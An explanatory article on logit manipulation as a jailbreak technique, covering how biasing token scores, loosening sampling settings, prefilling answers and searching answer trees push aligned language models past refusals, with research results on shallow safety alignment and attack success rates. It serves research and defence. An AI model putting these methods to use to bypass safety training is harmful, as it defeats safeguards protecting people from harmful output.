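# Logit manipulation as a jailbreak technique for aligned language models

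## How a language model picks its next token, and what a jailbreak changes

Logit manipulation is a way to make a language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Most jailbreaks change the text that the user sends. Logit manipulation changes the scores, or the rule that selects a token from them, and can leave the request unchanged.

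How much of this a user can do depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it with any selection rule. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users can reach it only through the provider's interface. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending models against these attacks, lists as targets both open models and hosted models whose interfaces expose the scores. The paper explains that these attacks are appealing because an attacker who can change the scores directly doesn't need a long computer search for a prompt that works.

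### From text to scores to a token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 1, an early open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) uses the phrase "Paris is the city" to show how a model predicts the next token. A tokenizer turns the phrase into a sequence of token numbers, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities.

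The raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means nothing by itself, because only the distances between logits count. The formula that converts them is the softmax. For a token i with logit z(i), the probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, since it multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction alike. Adding an amount b to one logit alone multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(b).

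Suppose a model has just received a request that it should refuse, and only three tokens could begin its answer: "I", which begins a refusal such as "I can't help with that", "Sure", and "The". Their logits are 5, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these logits are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A model that samples from these probabilities starts a refusal about 94% of the time. If an attacker adds 4 to the logit of "Sure", without changing the request or the model's parameters, its exponential rises to 403.4 and the sum to 554.6. The probability of "Sure" rises to about 0.73, and that of "I" drops to 0.27 although its logit is unchanged.

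The first token of an answer matters a lot because every later token depends on it. The model computes each token's probability given all the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Once an answer begins with "Sure", a refusal may no longer be the most likely continuation. How unlikely a refusal becomes depends on whether the model's safety training affects more than the first few tokens, and there is evidence that it often does not.

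### The settings that shape the draw

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text by choosing tokens one after another. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, treats it as a process that happens while the model runs, separate from training and prompt writing. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here "I". It is predictable, but methods of this kind tend to produce repetitive text, according to the survey. Drawing at random from the probabilities gives more variety, and three common settings adjust the draw.

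Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T).

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between tokens, and one above 1 narrows them. The probability of "Sure" is about 0.002 at T = 0.5, 0.05 at T = 1 and 0.16 at T = 2. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, temperature leaves every token in the vocabulary with some chance of being picked, so people nearly always combine it with a rule that excludes the least probable tokens.

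Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, sets all other logits to minus infinity so that those tokens have zero probability, and rescales the remaining probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, k = 2 keeps "I" and "Sure". With p = 0.9, only "I" is kept because its probability of 0.94 already passes the threshold, so a refusal becomes certain. With p = 0.95, "Sure" is kept as well.

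| Token | Logit | Probability | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4 added to "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 5 | 0.94 | 0.997 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.27 |
| "Sure" | 2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.73 |
| "The" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

Holtzman and colleagues wanted to improve the quality of generated text. Working with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, they found that sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text. They blamed the tail of the distribution, where tens of thousands of tokens are each improbable but together likely enough to be sampled. Their remedy had nothing to do with refusals, but such settings still matter for safety because, as the table shows, ordinary choices about style can move the probability of "Sure" anywhere between 0 and 0.16 without any attack on the scores.

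### Reading the scores and moving them

Some hosted services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. In the example they are −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07. The gaps between them, 3 and 1, are the same as the gaps between the logits, because taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit. A user who receives all the log probabilities can therefore use them in place of the logits, adding 4 to the value for "Sure" and applying the softmax again to get the same 0.73.

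As of October 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option to return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities. It also describes logit bias, a setting that adds a fixed amount, from −100 to 100, to the logits of tokens that the user names. Values near −100 should ban a token, and values near 100 should make it the only choice. The 4 added to "Sure" is a logit bias of this kind. According to the page, support for these settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

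Constrained decoding restricts the vocabulary at each step to tokens that keep the text valid under a required format or grammar, such as a schema for JSON, a common data format (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). Programmers use it when other software has to read the model's output, and OpenAI offers it for that reason. If the format requires a sentence to open with an article, "I" and "Sure" are blocked, and "The", the least likely of the three at 0.02, becomes certain. This grammar rule therefore also blocks "I", the usual opening of a refusal.

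With a prefill, the user writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues from there. A prefill of "Sure" has the same effect on the first position as giving that token a probability of one. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) states that vendors do not let users insert tokens into the model's part of a conversation, whereas people who run a model themselves can put any token anywhere. Anthropic was an exception at the time, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefills for fixing formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. Its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, states that any prefill returns an error, as it did with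 Claude Fable 5. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a software layer for calling many providers' models, Fable 5.1 also rejects any temperature or top-p value other than the default.

### What alignment trains, and where an attack steps in

Developers first pre-train a chat model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, so the model picks up harmful material too. They then fine-tune it on human preferences. Peláez-González and colleagues name helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the aims of this later training. Harmlessness includes refusing instructions that could lead to harm, and safety alignment here means the training that produces those refusals. In the example, this training puts "I" three points ahead of "Sure" when the request is harmful.

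Preference training changes how probable an answer is, but it does not necessarily remove the knowledge needed to produce it. The case for attacking the scores rests on that knowledge remaining in the model. Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), who present one such attack in *JULI*, argue that an aligned model often refuses a harmful question even though it still contains the knowledge needed to answer it.

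A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to produce what its alignment should have stopped. Wang, Hu and Wagner sort automated jailbreaks by what the attacker alters:

- The input. Another language model rewrites the request, or an optimisation procedure finds a string of tokens to append to it. The target model and its decoding stay as they were.
- The weights. The attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey, already reported work in which a handful of examples was enough to weaken alignment seriously.
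- The output. The attacker changes the scores, or the choice made from them, while the model is writing. Logit manipulation belongs here.

Rachidy and colleagues give the last of these a formal definition. At step t the model computes logits z. The attack is a function A that takes these logits, the tokens written so far and the prompt, and returns new logits:

z′ = A(z, tokens so far, prompt).

The model then applies the softmax to z′. One of the simplest choices of A adds 4 to the logit for "Sure". Other examples divide the logits by a temperature or set most of them to minus infinity. Because A takes the tokens so far as input, an attacker can intervene again whenever the answer drifts back towards a refusal, which isn't possible with a prompt sent once at the start.

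The "logits-based" category in the survey by Yi and colleagues is broader than logit manipulation because it also includes methods that read the logits to find a better prompt. The final attack in those methods is only text, so they are prompt-based jailbreaks even though the attacker needed to see the logits. Prefill is a borderline case. Wang, Hu and Wagner classify it as input manipulation, which is a fair description of what the user submits, but it fixes the opening tokens of the answer, as an attack on decoding would.

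### Four levels of access

An attacker with the full weights can do everything described so far: compute every logit, run any decoding rule, and retrain the model. The attacker can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. GCG, a well-known 2023 method for finding adversarial prompts, needs these gradients, although the prompt it finds is ordinary input.

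An attacker with full probabilities but no weights can see the probability of every token at each step and recompute the choice with altered scores, but cannot retrain the model or compute gradients. Hosted services rarely provide full probabilities. LINT, a 2023 attack that selects from a model's less likely tokens, needs the 500 most probable tokens at each position, and Wang, Hu and Wagner observed in 2025 that services usually returned at most 20.

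Seeing only the top few log probabilities is a separate level of access. If an interface returned two values in the three-token example, the attacker would see −0.07 for "I" and −3.07 for "Sure", and would know only that every other token has a lower value. The attacker could still add 4 to "Sure", which would rank it first.

In the last case, the interface returns only sampled text, without any probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*. An attacker can estimate the probabilities by asking for the same next token many times and counting the results, but the estimates are rough. In twenty draws from the example, "Sure" would appear about once on average, with a 38 per cent chance of not appearing at all. The attacker also has to repeat the sampling at each position where they want an estimate.

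An attacker who can see the scores also needs a way to control which token comes next. Unless the interface has a setting such as logit bias, the attacker must choose a token outside the service, send it back as part of the answer and ask the model to continue. Wang, Li and colleagues state that their method assumes an interface that accepts a partly written answer, or prefill. A provider that refuses prefills should therefore block this route even if its models would be vulnerable to it.

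Many papers use a coarser division into white-box attacks, which need access to a model's internals, and black-box attacks, which do not, but they define these terms differently. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reserves "black-box" for attackers who see only inputs and outputs, and classifies attacks that use logits as white-box attacks with partial access. *JULI* uses "black-box" for a setting where the attacker does not know the weights but can see all log probabilities. Papers that claim to have broken a black-box model can therefore assume attackers with quite different amounts of information.

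### How researchers measure success

Researchers test attacks on standard collections of harmful requests, three of which recur:

- AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, covering illegal activity and other harmful content.
- MaliciousInstruct has 100 harmful instructions on a range of topics.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, on which Wu and colleagues compared GPT and DeepSeek models.

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which an attack counts as having worked. This rate depends on how the evaluator judges success. Keyword matching looks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. It takes little compute, but it errs in both directions. It counts gibberish as a success because gibberish contains no refusal, and it may count an answer that supplies the harmful content as a failure because the answer adds an ethical disclaimer.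 The second error is one reason Rachidy and colleagues used a language model as the judge instead. Logit manipulation makes the first error worse, because an attack that lowers the logits of refusal words will pass a keyword test almost by construction, whatever the answer contains.

A judge score rates the content of the answer. The judge is a person or, far more often, another model. Rachidy and colleagues asked theirs for a verdict of safe or unsafe and reported the share of unsafe answers as the attack success rate. Wang, Hu and Wagner asked for a grade out of 5 and reported averages. They found that the usual harmfulness grade was too high because judges gave good marks to answers that merely agreed to help or were partly unreadable. So they added a second grade, the Harmful Info Score, whose instructions emphasize how informative and well written the answer is. Two of the three researchers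 then marked 120 answers by hand, and the new grade agreed with their marks better than the older measures did. This is modest support, since the sample is small and the markers had helped to devise the grade. But the fault it addresses is real, and different measures can give quite different results for the same attack.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. In the three-token example, a single draw opens with "Sure" about 5 per cent of the time, while at least one of twenty draws does so about 62 per cent of the time. A success rate that counts the best of many answers is therefore not comparable with one that uses a single answer per request.

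## Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

If a model is made to start its answer with "Sure", whether it goes on to comply depends on how far into the answer safety training has changed its token probabilities. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. They called this shallow safety alignment.

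An extreme case shows why it is a problem. If h is a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ is its first token, the probability of the whole answer is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the product is also zero, and the model will pass any test that sends it a request and reads the reply. But the second factor can still be 1, and then anyone who supplies h₁ gets the rest of the response.

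### A refusal opening on a model without safety training

Qi and colleagues studied the base and aligned chat versions of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) and Google's Gemma 7B (2024). The base versions have only had pre-training. The test set was HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The aligned Llama 2 began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

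The researchers then gave such openings to the base models and let them continue. Without an opening, the Llama 2 base model produced harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%. With four other openings, the rates were between 2.7% and 16.4%. Pre-training alone can explain this, because a text that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. A developer could therefore make a model look about as safe as an aligned one just by training it to begin its answers to harmful requests with a few words of refusal.

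Base models may already be able to recognize prompts that call for a refusal. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the values a model computes internally while reading a prompt. After the first few layers, the classifiers separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with over 95% accuracy, in base models as well as chat models. They argue that safety training mainly links this existing distinction to the opening words of a refusal. The harmful prompts came from published test sets and the ordinary ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the classifiers may also have picked up some differences in style.

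### Comparing two models token by token

The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that real safety training takes it. To find out, researchers compare an aligned and an unaligned model at each position of the same answer, usually by KL divergence. For a safe model P and an unsafe model Q, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, compute

D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) = Σᵥ P(v | q, y₍<t₎) · log [ P(v | q, y₍<t₎) / Q(v | q, y₍<t₎) ],

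where q is the question, y₍<t₎ is the answer before position t, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. In words: for each possible next token, divide its probability under the safe model by its probability under the unsafe one and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, giving each token a weight equal to its probability under the safe model. The result is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they move apart.

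In the three-token example, the aligned model gives "I", "Sure" and "The" probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If an unaligned version gave them 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, the divergence between the two models would be about 1.9. Later in the answer, the aligned model might give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the unaligned model might give them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence would then be about 0.02.

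Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between aligned and base models along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later for both Llama 2 and Gemma.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a different pair of models. Their safe model was the 7B chat version of Llama 2, and their unsafe model was a copy that they had trained on harmful questions and answers until it answered over 95% of malicious questions. Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence started high and fell as the answer went on. More than half of the ten tokens that each model ranked highest were the same, and the share rose as the answer grew longer. This count ignores order, so "I" and "Sure" could swap first and second place without changing it, although in the example that swap is the difference between refusing and answering.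 The finding led them to an attack in which small models steer a large one at the start of its answer.

The 13B chat model diverged more from the unsafe 7B model than the 7B chat model did. Zhao and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that stronger models resist jailbreaks better, but the evidence is weak. The unsafe model is a retrained copy of the 7B chat model, so it would resemble that model more closely anyway.

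Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on the first few tokens to the examples it uses. People who write model answers for training don't write a harmful opening followed by a refusal, because such a text would be unnatural. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it generates itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates the harmful continuations that would be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, based on a language model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. When the opening largely determines the later tokens, training updates change their probabilities only weakly, so most of the learning happens in the early tokens. The first step of the proof holds for any alignment objective.

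A falling KL curve can also have a cause unrelated to safety training. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), a paper on speeding up reasoning models, found that the predictions of base and instruction-tuned models differed less as the preceding text grew longer. The paper did not study refusals. A long shared text narrows what can plausibly come next, so two models' predictions will tend to be more similar whatever their safety training. KL curves alone therefore can't establish that refusals depend on the first few tokens, and experiments that change those tokens are better evidence.

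### Changing the opening, or protecting it

Qi and colleagues gave aligned models the first tokens of a harmful answer and let them finish it. With Llama 2, the attack success rate was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after twenty and 57.0% after forty, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the effect. When the researchers trained the model further to recover from such openings, the same prefills rarely worked, which suggests that the original safety training was too shallow.

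In the same figures, 43% of attempts failed even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, so some resistance may well have survived the opening. Not all of these failures were necessarily refusals, since the base model, which had no safety training, also gave harmless answers to 31% of the instructions. Forcing a single word is also less effective than forcing a longer opening. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier test in which making Llama 2 begin with "Sure" succeeded only 33% of the time.

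Further training can remove alignment altogether. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples and tracked each token position separately. The first few positions had the largest errors, the largest updates and the largest changes in the model's probabilities. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six.

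They then repeated the training with a penalty for departing from the aligned model's probabilities, which was strong over the first five tokens and weak after that. The penalty cut the attack's success rate after training on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama 2, and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma. In most cases, both models still learned harmless tasks about as well as without it, so the penalty hadn't just stopped them from learning. Protecting five positions in answers of a few hundred tokens preserved most of the refusals, which is hard to explain unless refusals depend mostly on those positions.

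### The logit gap at the first token

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, propose a measure of how firmly a model leans towards refusal at the first position. They call it the refusal–affirmation logit gap:

Δ₀ = ℓ(refusal) − ℓ(affirmation).

Here ℓ(refusal) is the highest logit among a list of tokens that typically open refusals, and ℓ(affirmation) is the highest among tokens that open compliant answers. In the three-token example, the gap Δ₀ is 5 − 2 = 3. Because Δ₀ is a difference between logits, exp(Δ₀) gives the odds of the leading refusal token against the leading affirmative one, or about 20 to 1 in this example.

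In a revised version of the paper from 2026, Li and Liu report the gap for base and aligned versions of three small models on the AdvBench prompts. The odds in the table are calculated from the medians they report.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned | Odds of refusal token, base | Odds of refusal token, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 | 1 to 45 | 4.5 to 1 |
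| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 | 2.2 to 1 | 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 14.8 | 11 to 1 | 2.7 million to 1 |

Alignment widened the gap on at least 97.5% of the prompts in every family, but the size of the increase varied widely. At the median, the aligned Qwen model favours refusal only slightly, and ordinary random sampling could sometimes lead it to comply instead. That would almost never happen with the aligned Llama and Gemma models, whose base versions already slightly favoured refusal when given the prompts in chat format.

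A measure taken at the first token is useful only if refusals start there. Li and Liu found that the first token came from their refusal list on 92.1% to 98.8% of the prompts. Most of the exceptions were longer openings such as "I'm sorry, but". Li and Liu claim to measure only this first-token margin, not a model's overall safety. This limit is particularly important for logit manipulation, because an attacker who controls the logits can add enough to overcome any margin, and the outcome then depends on the later tokens. Against other failures, a wide margin does help. It makes the model less likely to sample a non-refusal token by chance, and it makes a jailbreak prompt harder to find.

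### Harmful answers among the likely candidates

In *JULI*, Wang, Hu and Wagner examined those later tokens. They took 100 harmful prompts with reference answers and counted how often the reference answer's next token was among an aligned model's highest-ranked candidates. For several models, over 85% of the tokens were in the top five. The researchers conclude that the log probabilities reveal information that the model leaves out when it refuses.

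The result fits the shallow alignment thesis, but it doesn't show that the model would produce the whole answer unaided. At each position in a reference answer, Wang, Hu and Wagner give the model the request and the answer so far, and collect its scores for the next token. A wrong choice at one position therefore never affects the next. A model writing by itself has to continue from its own choices, and it would usually start with a refusal.

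A token in the top five also isn't necessarily the one the model would pick. An attacker has to choose the right candidate at every position, and a 100-token answer allows 5¹⁰⁰ combinations of top-five candidates. *JULI* trains a small network to make that choice. If each token had an independent 85% chance of being in the top five, all 100 tokens would be there about once in 11 million times. Real tokens depend on one another, so the true figure will differ, but an 85% rate still leaves an average of 15 tokens outside the top five. Those tokens may well be the ones that carry the specific information, because grammar and the preceding words make much of any text easy to predict.

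### Changes further into the answer

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found effects of safety training well past the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly alignment suppresses each token yₜ of an unsafe answer:

δ(t) = log p_unaligned(yₜ) − log p_aligned(yₜ),

with both probabilities conditional on the request and the answer so far. Between positions 20 and 100, the baseline models averaged 3.3, which means that alignment had made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less probable. Training in stages raised the average to 9.0. Even the baseline figure is far from zero.

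This conflicts with the KL curves less than it may seem to. Suppose alignment lowers the probability of an unsafe token from 0.05 to 0.002 and keeps the relative probabilities of the other tokens the same. The unsafe token is now 25 times less likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.04, because KL weights each token by its probability under the aligned model, which is very small for this token. KL can therefore be low late in an answer even when alignment strongly suppresses tokens that were already unlikely.

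Two other comparisons support this, but more weakly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counted the tokens that a base Llama model rated as more probable than an aligned one did. At the first three positions, there were 45 such tokens on harmful material against 30 on harmless material. From position 15 onwards, the difference narrowed to 35 against 25. However, the base model was Llama 3.1 and the aligned one Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release. In an example from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an aligned Qwen model gave a harmful completion lower probability as the text became more unethical, while the base model gave the same tokens much higher probabilities.

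Averages over positions can also hide large shifts at particular tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the average change was largest near the start of an answer, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end, but individual answers had large shifts scattered throughout. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* found that a reasoning model differed from a smaller instruction-tuned one mainly at the beginnings of sentences, in phrases that signal thinking. Neither paper tested whether models turn back towards a refusal at the start of a new sentence, though that would be a natural place to do so. The closest safety result is in *EOPSA* (2026), where safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of the tokens compared between two versions of a model but accounted for 48.3% of the total KL divergence.

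A model's internal state can also change without much effect on its words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn at different depths of a harmful answer, and examined the internal state at those markers. The deeper the markers were placed, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. So the information that could trigger a late refusal may be present while the model continues to answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that such findings fit the shallow hypothesis in selected models and settings, but don't establish that training after the base stage affects only style.

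### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the evidence so far concerns chat models that answer immediately. Many current models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and any part of it can affect whether they refuse. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. In all four models, whether the model refused a given prompt varied substantially less among answers from the same chain than across all five chains, which shows that the reasoning affects refusal.

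To find where a model settles on refusing or complying, researchers cut its chains of thought after each sentence and had it complete the rest ten times. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains of thought for the same prompt led to different outcomes. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the outcome settled more gradually.

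The distilled model looks much like the older chat models, except that the decisive opening tokens are in its reasoning rather than its answer. GPT-OSS-20B fits that description less well. OpenAI trained it explicitly to reason about safety policies, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for the distilled model. That may explain the difference, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the prompts, chosen for their unstable outcomes, are not typical.

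More recent work is also divided. *First Token Matters* (2026) traces safety failures in large reasoning models to the first token of the reasoning, where a short safety-related text could work better than a longer one. But reasoning can also undo a refusal that the model would otherwise have given. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), Qwen3-8B refused 92% of the time under a prompt-based attack, but only 29% when the researchers also induced long reasoning.

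Training that makes a model reason about safety seems to spread the change over more tokens. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model assesses a conversation before it decides whether to answer. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Both results describe models with new training methods, so they show that deeper alignment is possible but not how common it is. Outsiders can't make the same measurement on the leading hosted models, because it requires full probabilities from both the released model and an unaligned version of it.

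## Changing the sampling settings and forcing chosen tokens

If a refusal depends mainly on its first few tokens, an attacker may not have to change the scores at all, because sampling more freely from the model's own probabilities will sometimes produce a different opening. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) built an attack on this in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They left the weights of open-weight models unchanged, but varied the temperature, top-k and top-p and removed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions before a conversation.

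In the three-token example, the chance that at least one of ten draws opens with "Sure" is about 2% at a temperature of 0.5, 38% at 1 and 83% at 2. An attacker can throw away the refusals and keep any answer that complies.

### Looser sampling on Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues ran this attack on two chat versions of Llama 2 as a baseline for their own attack. They report the best result for each kind of setting and estimate that the attack takes around ten runs of the model. They also used GPT-4 to rate how harmful the answers were. The table gives their results on AdvBench.

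| Model | Setting changed | Attack success rate | GPT-4 harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | None | 1.3% | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | Temperature | 94.0% | 2.43 |
| Llama 2 13B | Top-k | 95.9% | 2.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | Top-p | 94.8% | 2.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | Temperature | 80.3% | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | Top-k | 61.9% | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | Top-p | 61.3% | 1.23 |

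The success rates make the attack look far more powerful than GPT-4's ratings do. With the best top-k value, 61.9% of the attempts on the 70B model counted as successes, but the average rating rose only from 1.00 to 1.13. For comparison, a 7B model that the researchers had trained to comply averaged 3.47. If GPT-4 rated the failures like ordinary refusals, the successes averaged about 1.2. Under the AdvBench convention, an answer counts as a success if it contains no refusal phrases, so many of these answers probably avoided the phrases without containing much harm. The attack did better on MaliciousInstruct, where its success rate on the 70B model was 86% to 99%, with ratings between 2.05 and 2.49.

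According to Zhao and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported no successful attacks when the system prompt stayed in place. A system prompt protects an open-weight model very little, because anyone who runs the model can delete the prompt. It gives more protection to a service that fixes the system prompt itself and lets users adjust only the sampling.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to defend the 13B model by briefly training it to make 200 harmful answers less likely. This hardly affected its scores on general tests. The sampling attack's success rate fell by 20 to 40 percentage points, but the attack still worked at least half the time by the same lenient measure.

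### Searching the tree of likely answers

A few random draws can miss a harmful answer that a setting allows. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, search for such answers systematically. Their program, BOA, takes a model, a prompt, a decoding rule and a judge. It looks for an answer r that the judge considers harmful and that satisfies

Pr(r | prompt) ≥ ε · L(n).

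Here n is the length of r in tokens, and L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of an answer under the same decoding rule. The researchers estimate L(n) from answers to harmless prompts. The number ε sets how much less likely than average r may be. The threshold has to depend on length because a text's probability shrinks with every token. The researchers call this the jailbreak oracle problem because a perfect solution would determine for any prompt whether such an answer exists.

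The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. Even with three candidates at each position, there are about 3.5 billion different 20-token answers, which is too many to check. BOA first draws a few ordinary samples, which is enough for prompts that the model answers easily. If none of the samples is harmful, BOA searches the tree, always extending the partial answer with the best score so far.

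To score a partial answer, BOA generates several continuations, has a judge grade each one and averages the grades. It picks the early tokens of each continuation at random from those the rule allows, ignoring their probabilities, because an aligned model puts most of the probability on refusals there. It samples later tokens according to the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent. A search can end with a harmful answer or with proof that none exists above the threshold. If it reaches its ten-minute limit first, the result is inconclusive.

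The researchers tested eight open-weight models on 128 harmful prompts, using each model's default decoding settings and an ε of 10⁻⁴. For comparison, they ran plain random sampling for as many tokens as BOA processed.

| Model | Year | Prompts broken by random sampling | Prompts broken by BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 2023 | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
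| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2024 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2024 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2025 | 14.1% | 21.1% |

With the request and default settings unchanged, one of the two 2025 models gave harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts and the other to a third. Newer models were not consistently safer than older ones, and Llama 2 was the most resistant. For most models, the search found harmful answers to only a few more prompts than random sampling did. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, for which the search found harmful answers to 31 prompts, compared with 15 for random sampling.

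### Results under other decoding rules

The decoding rule mattered much more than the search method. With Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful answers for 24% of the prompts under the default top-p rule, but for over 90% under top-k, for every k tested. Top-p can remove every alternative to a refusal, as it did at p = 0.9 in the three-token example, whereas top-k with a k of 2 or more always keeps a second token, however probable the first one is.

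On 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA failed under the default setting but succeeded under every alternative. Lin and colleagues take this as support for Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that alignment training overfits to the default decoding settings. A simpler possible explanation is that looser rules admit unlikely tokens that the default rule cuts off, whatever settings the training used.

It is also unclear how many of the 30 prompts were safe under the default setting. Of the 128 prompts, BOA found a harmful answer for 31 and ran out of time on 89, so it exhausted the tree for only 8. At least 22 of the 30 prompts therefore seem safe only because the search timed out.

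A discovered answer may also be very unlikely to appear in practice. Lin and colleagues describe an ε of 10⁻⁴ as covering jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 generations, but they define ε relative to the probability of an average answer, so much rarer jailbreaks also count. If an average 20-token answer has a probability of one in a million, a harmful answer with a probability of one in ten billion qualifies. The chance of drawing any harmful answer could be far higher, because there may be many with slightly different wording, but the discovery rate doesn't measure that chance. Setting ε to 1 gives better evidence of practical risk, because a harmful answer must then be at least as likely as an average one. Under this stricter test, BOA still found one for 12.5% of the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B.

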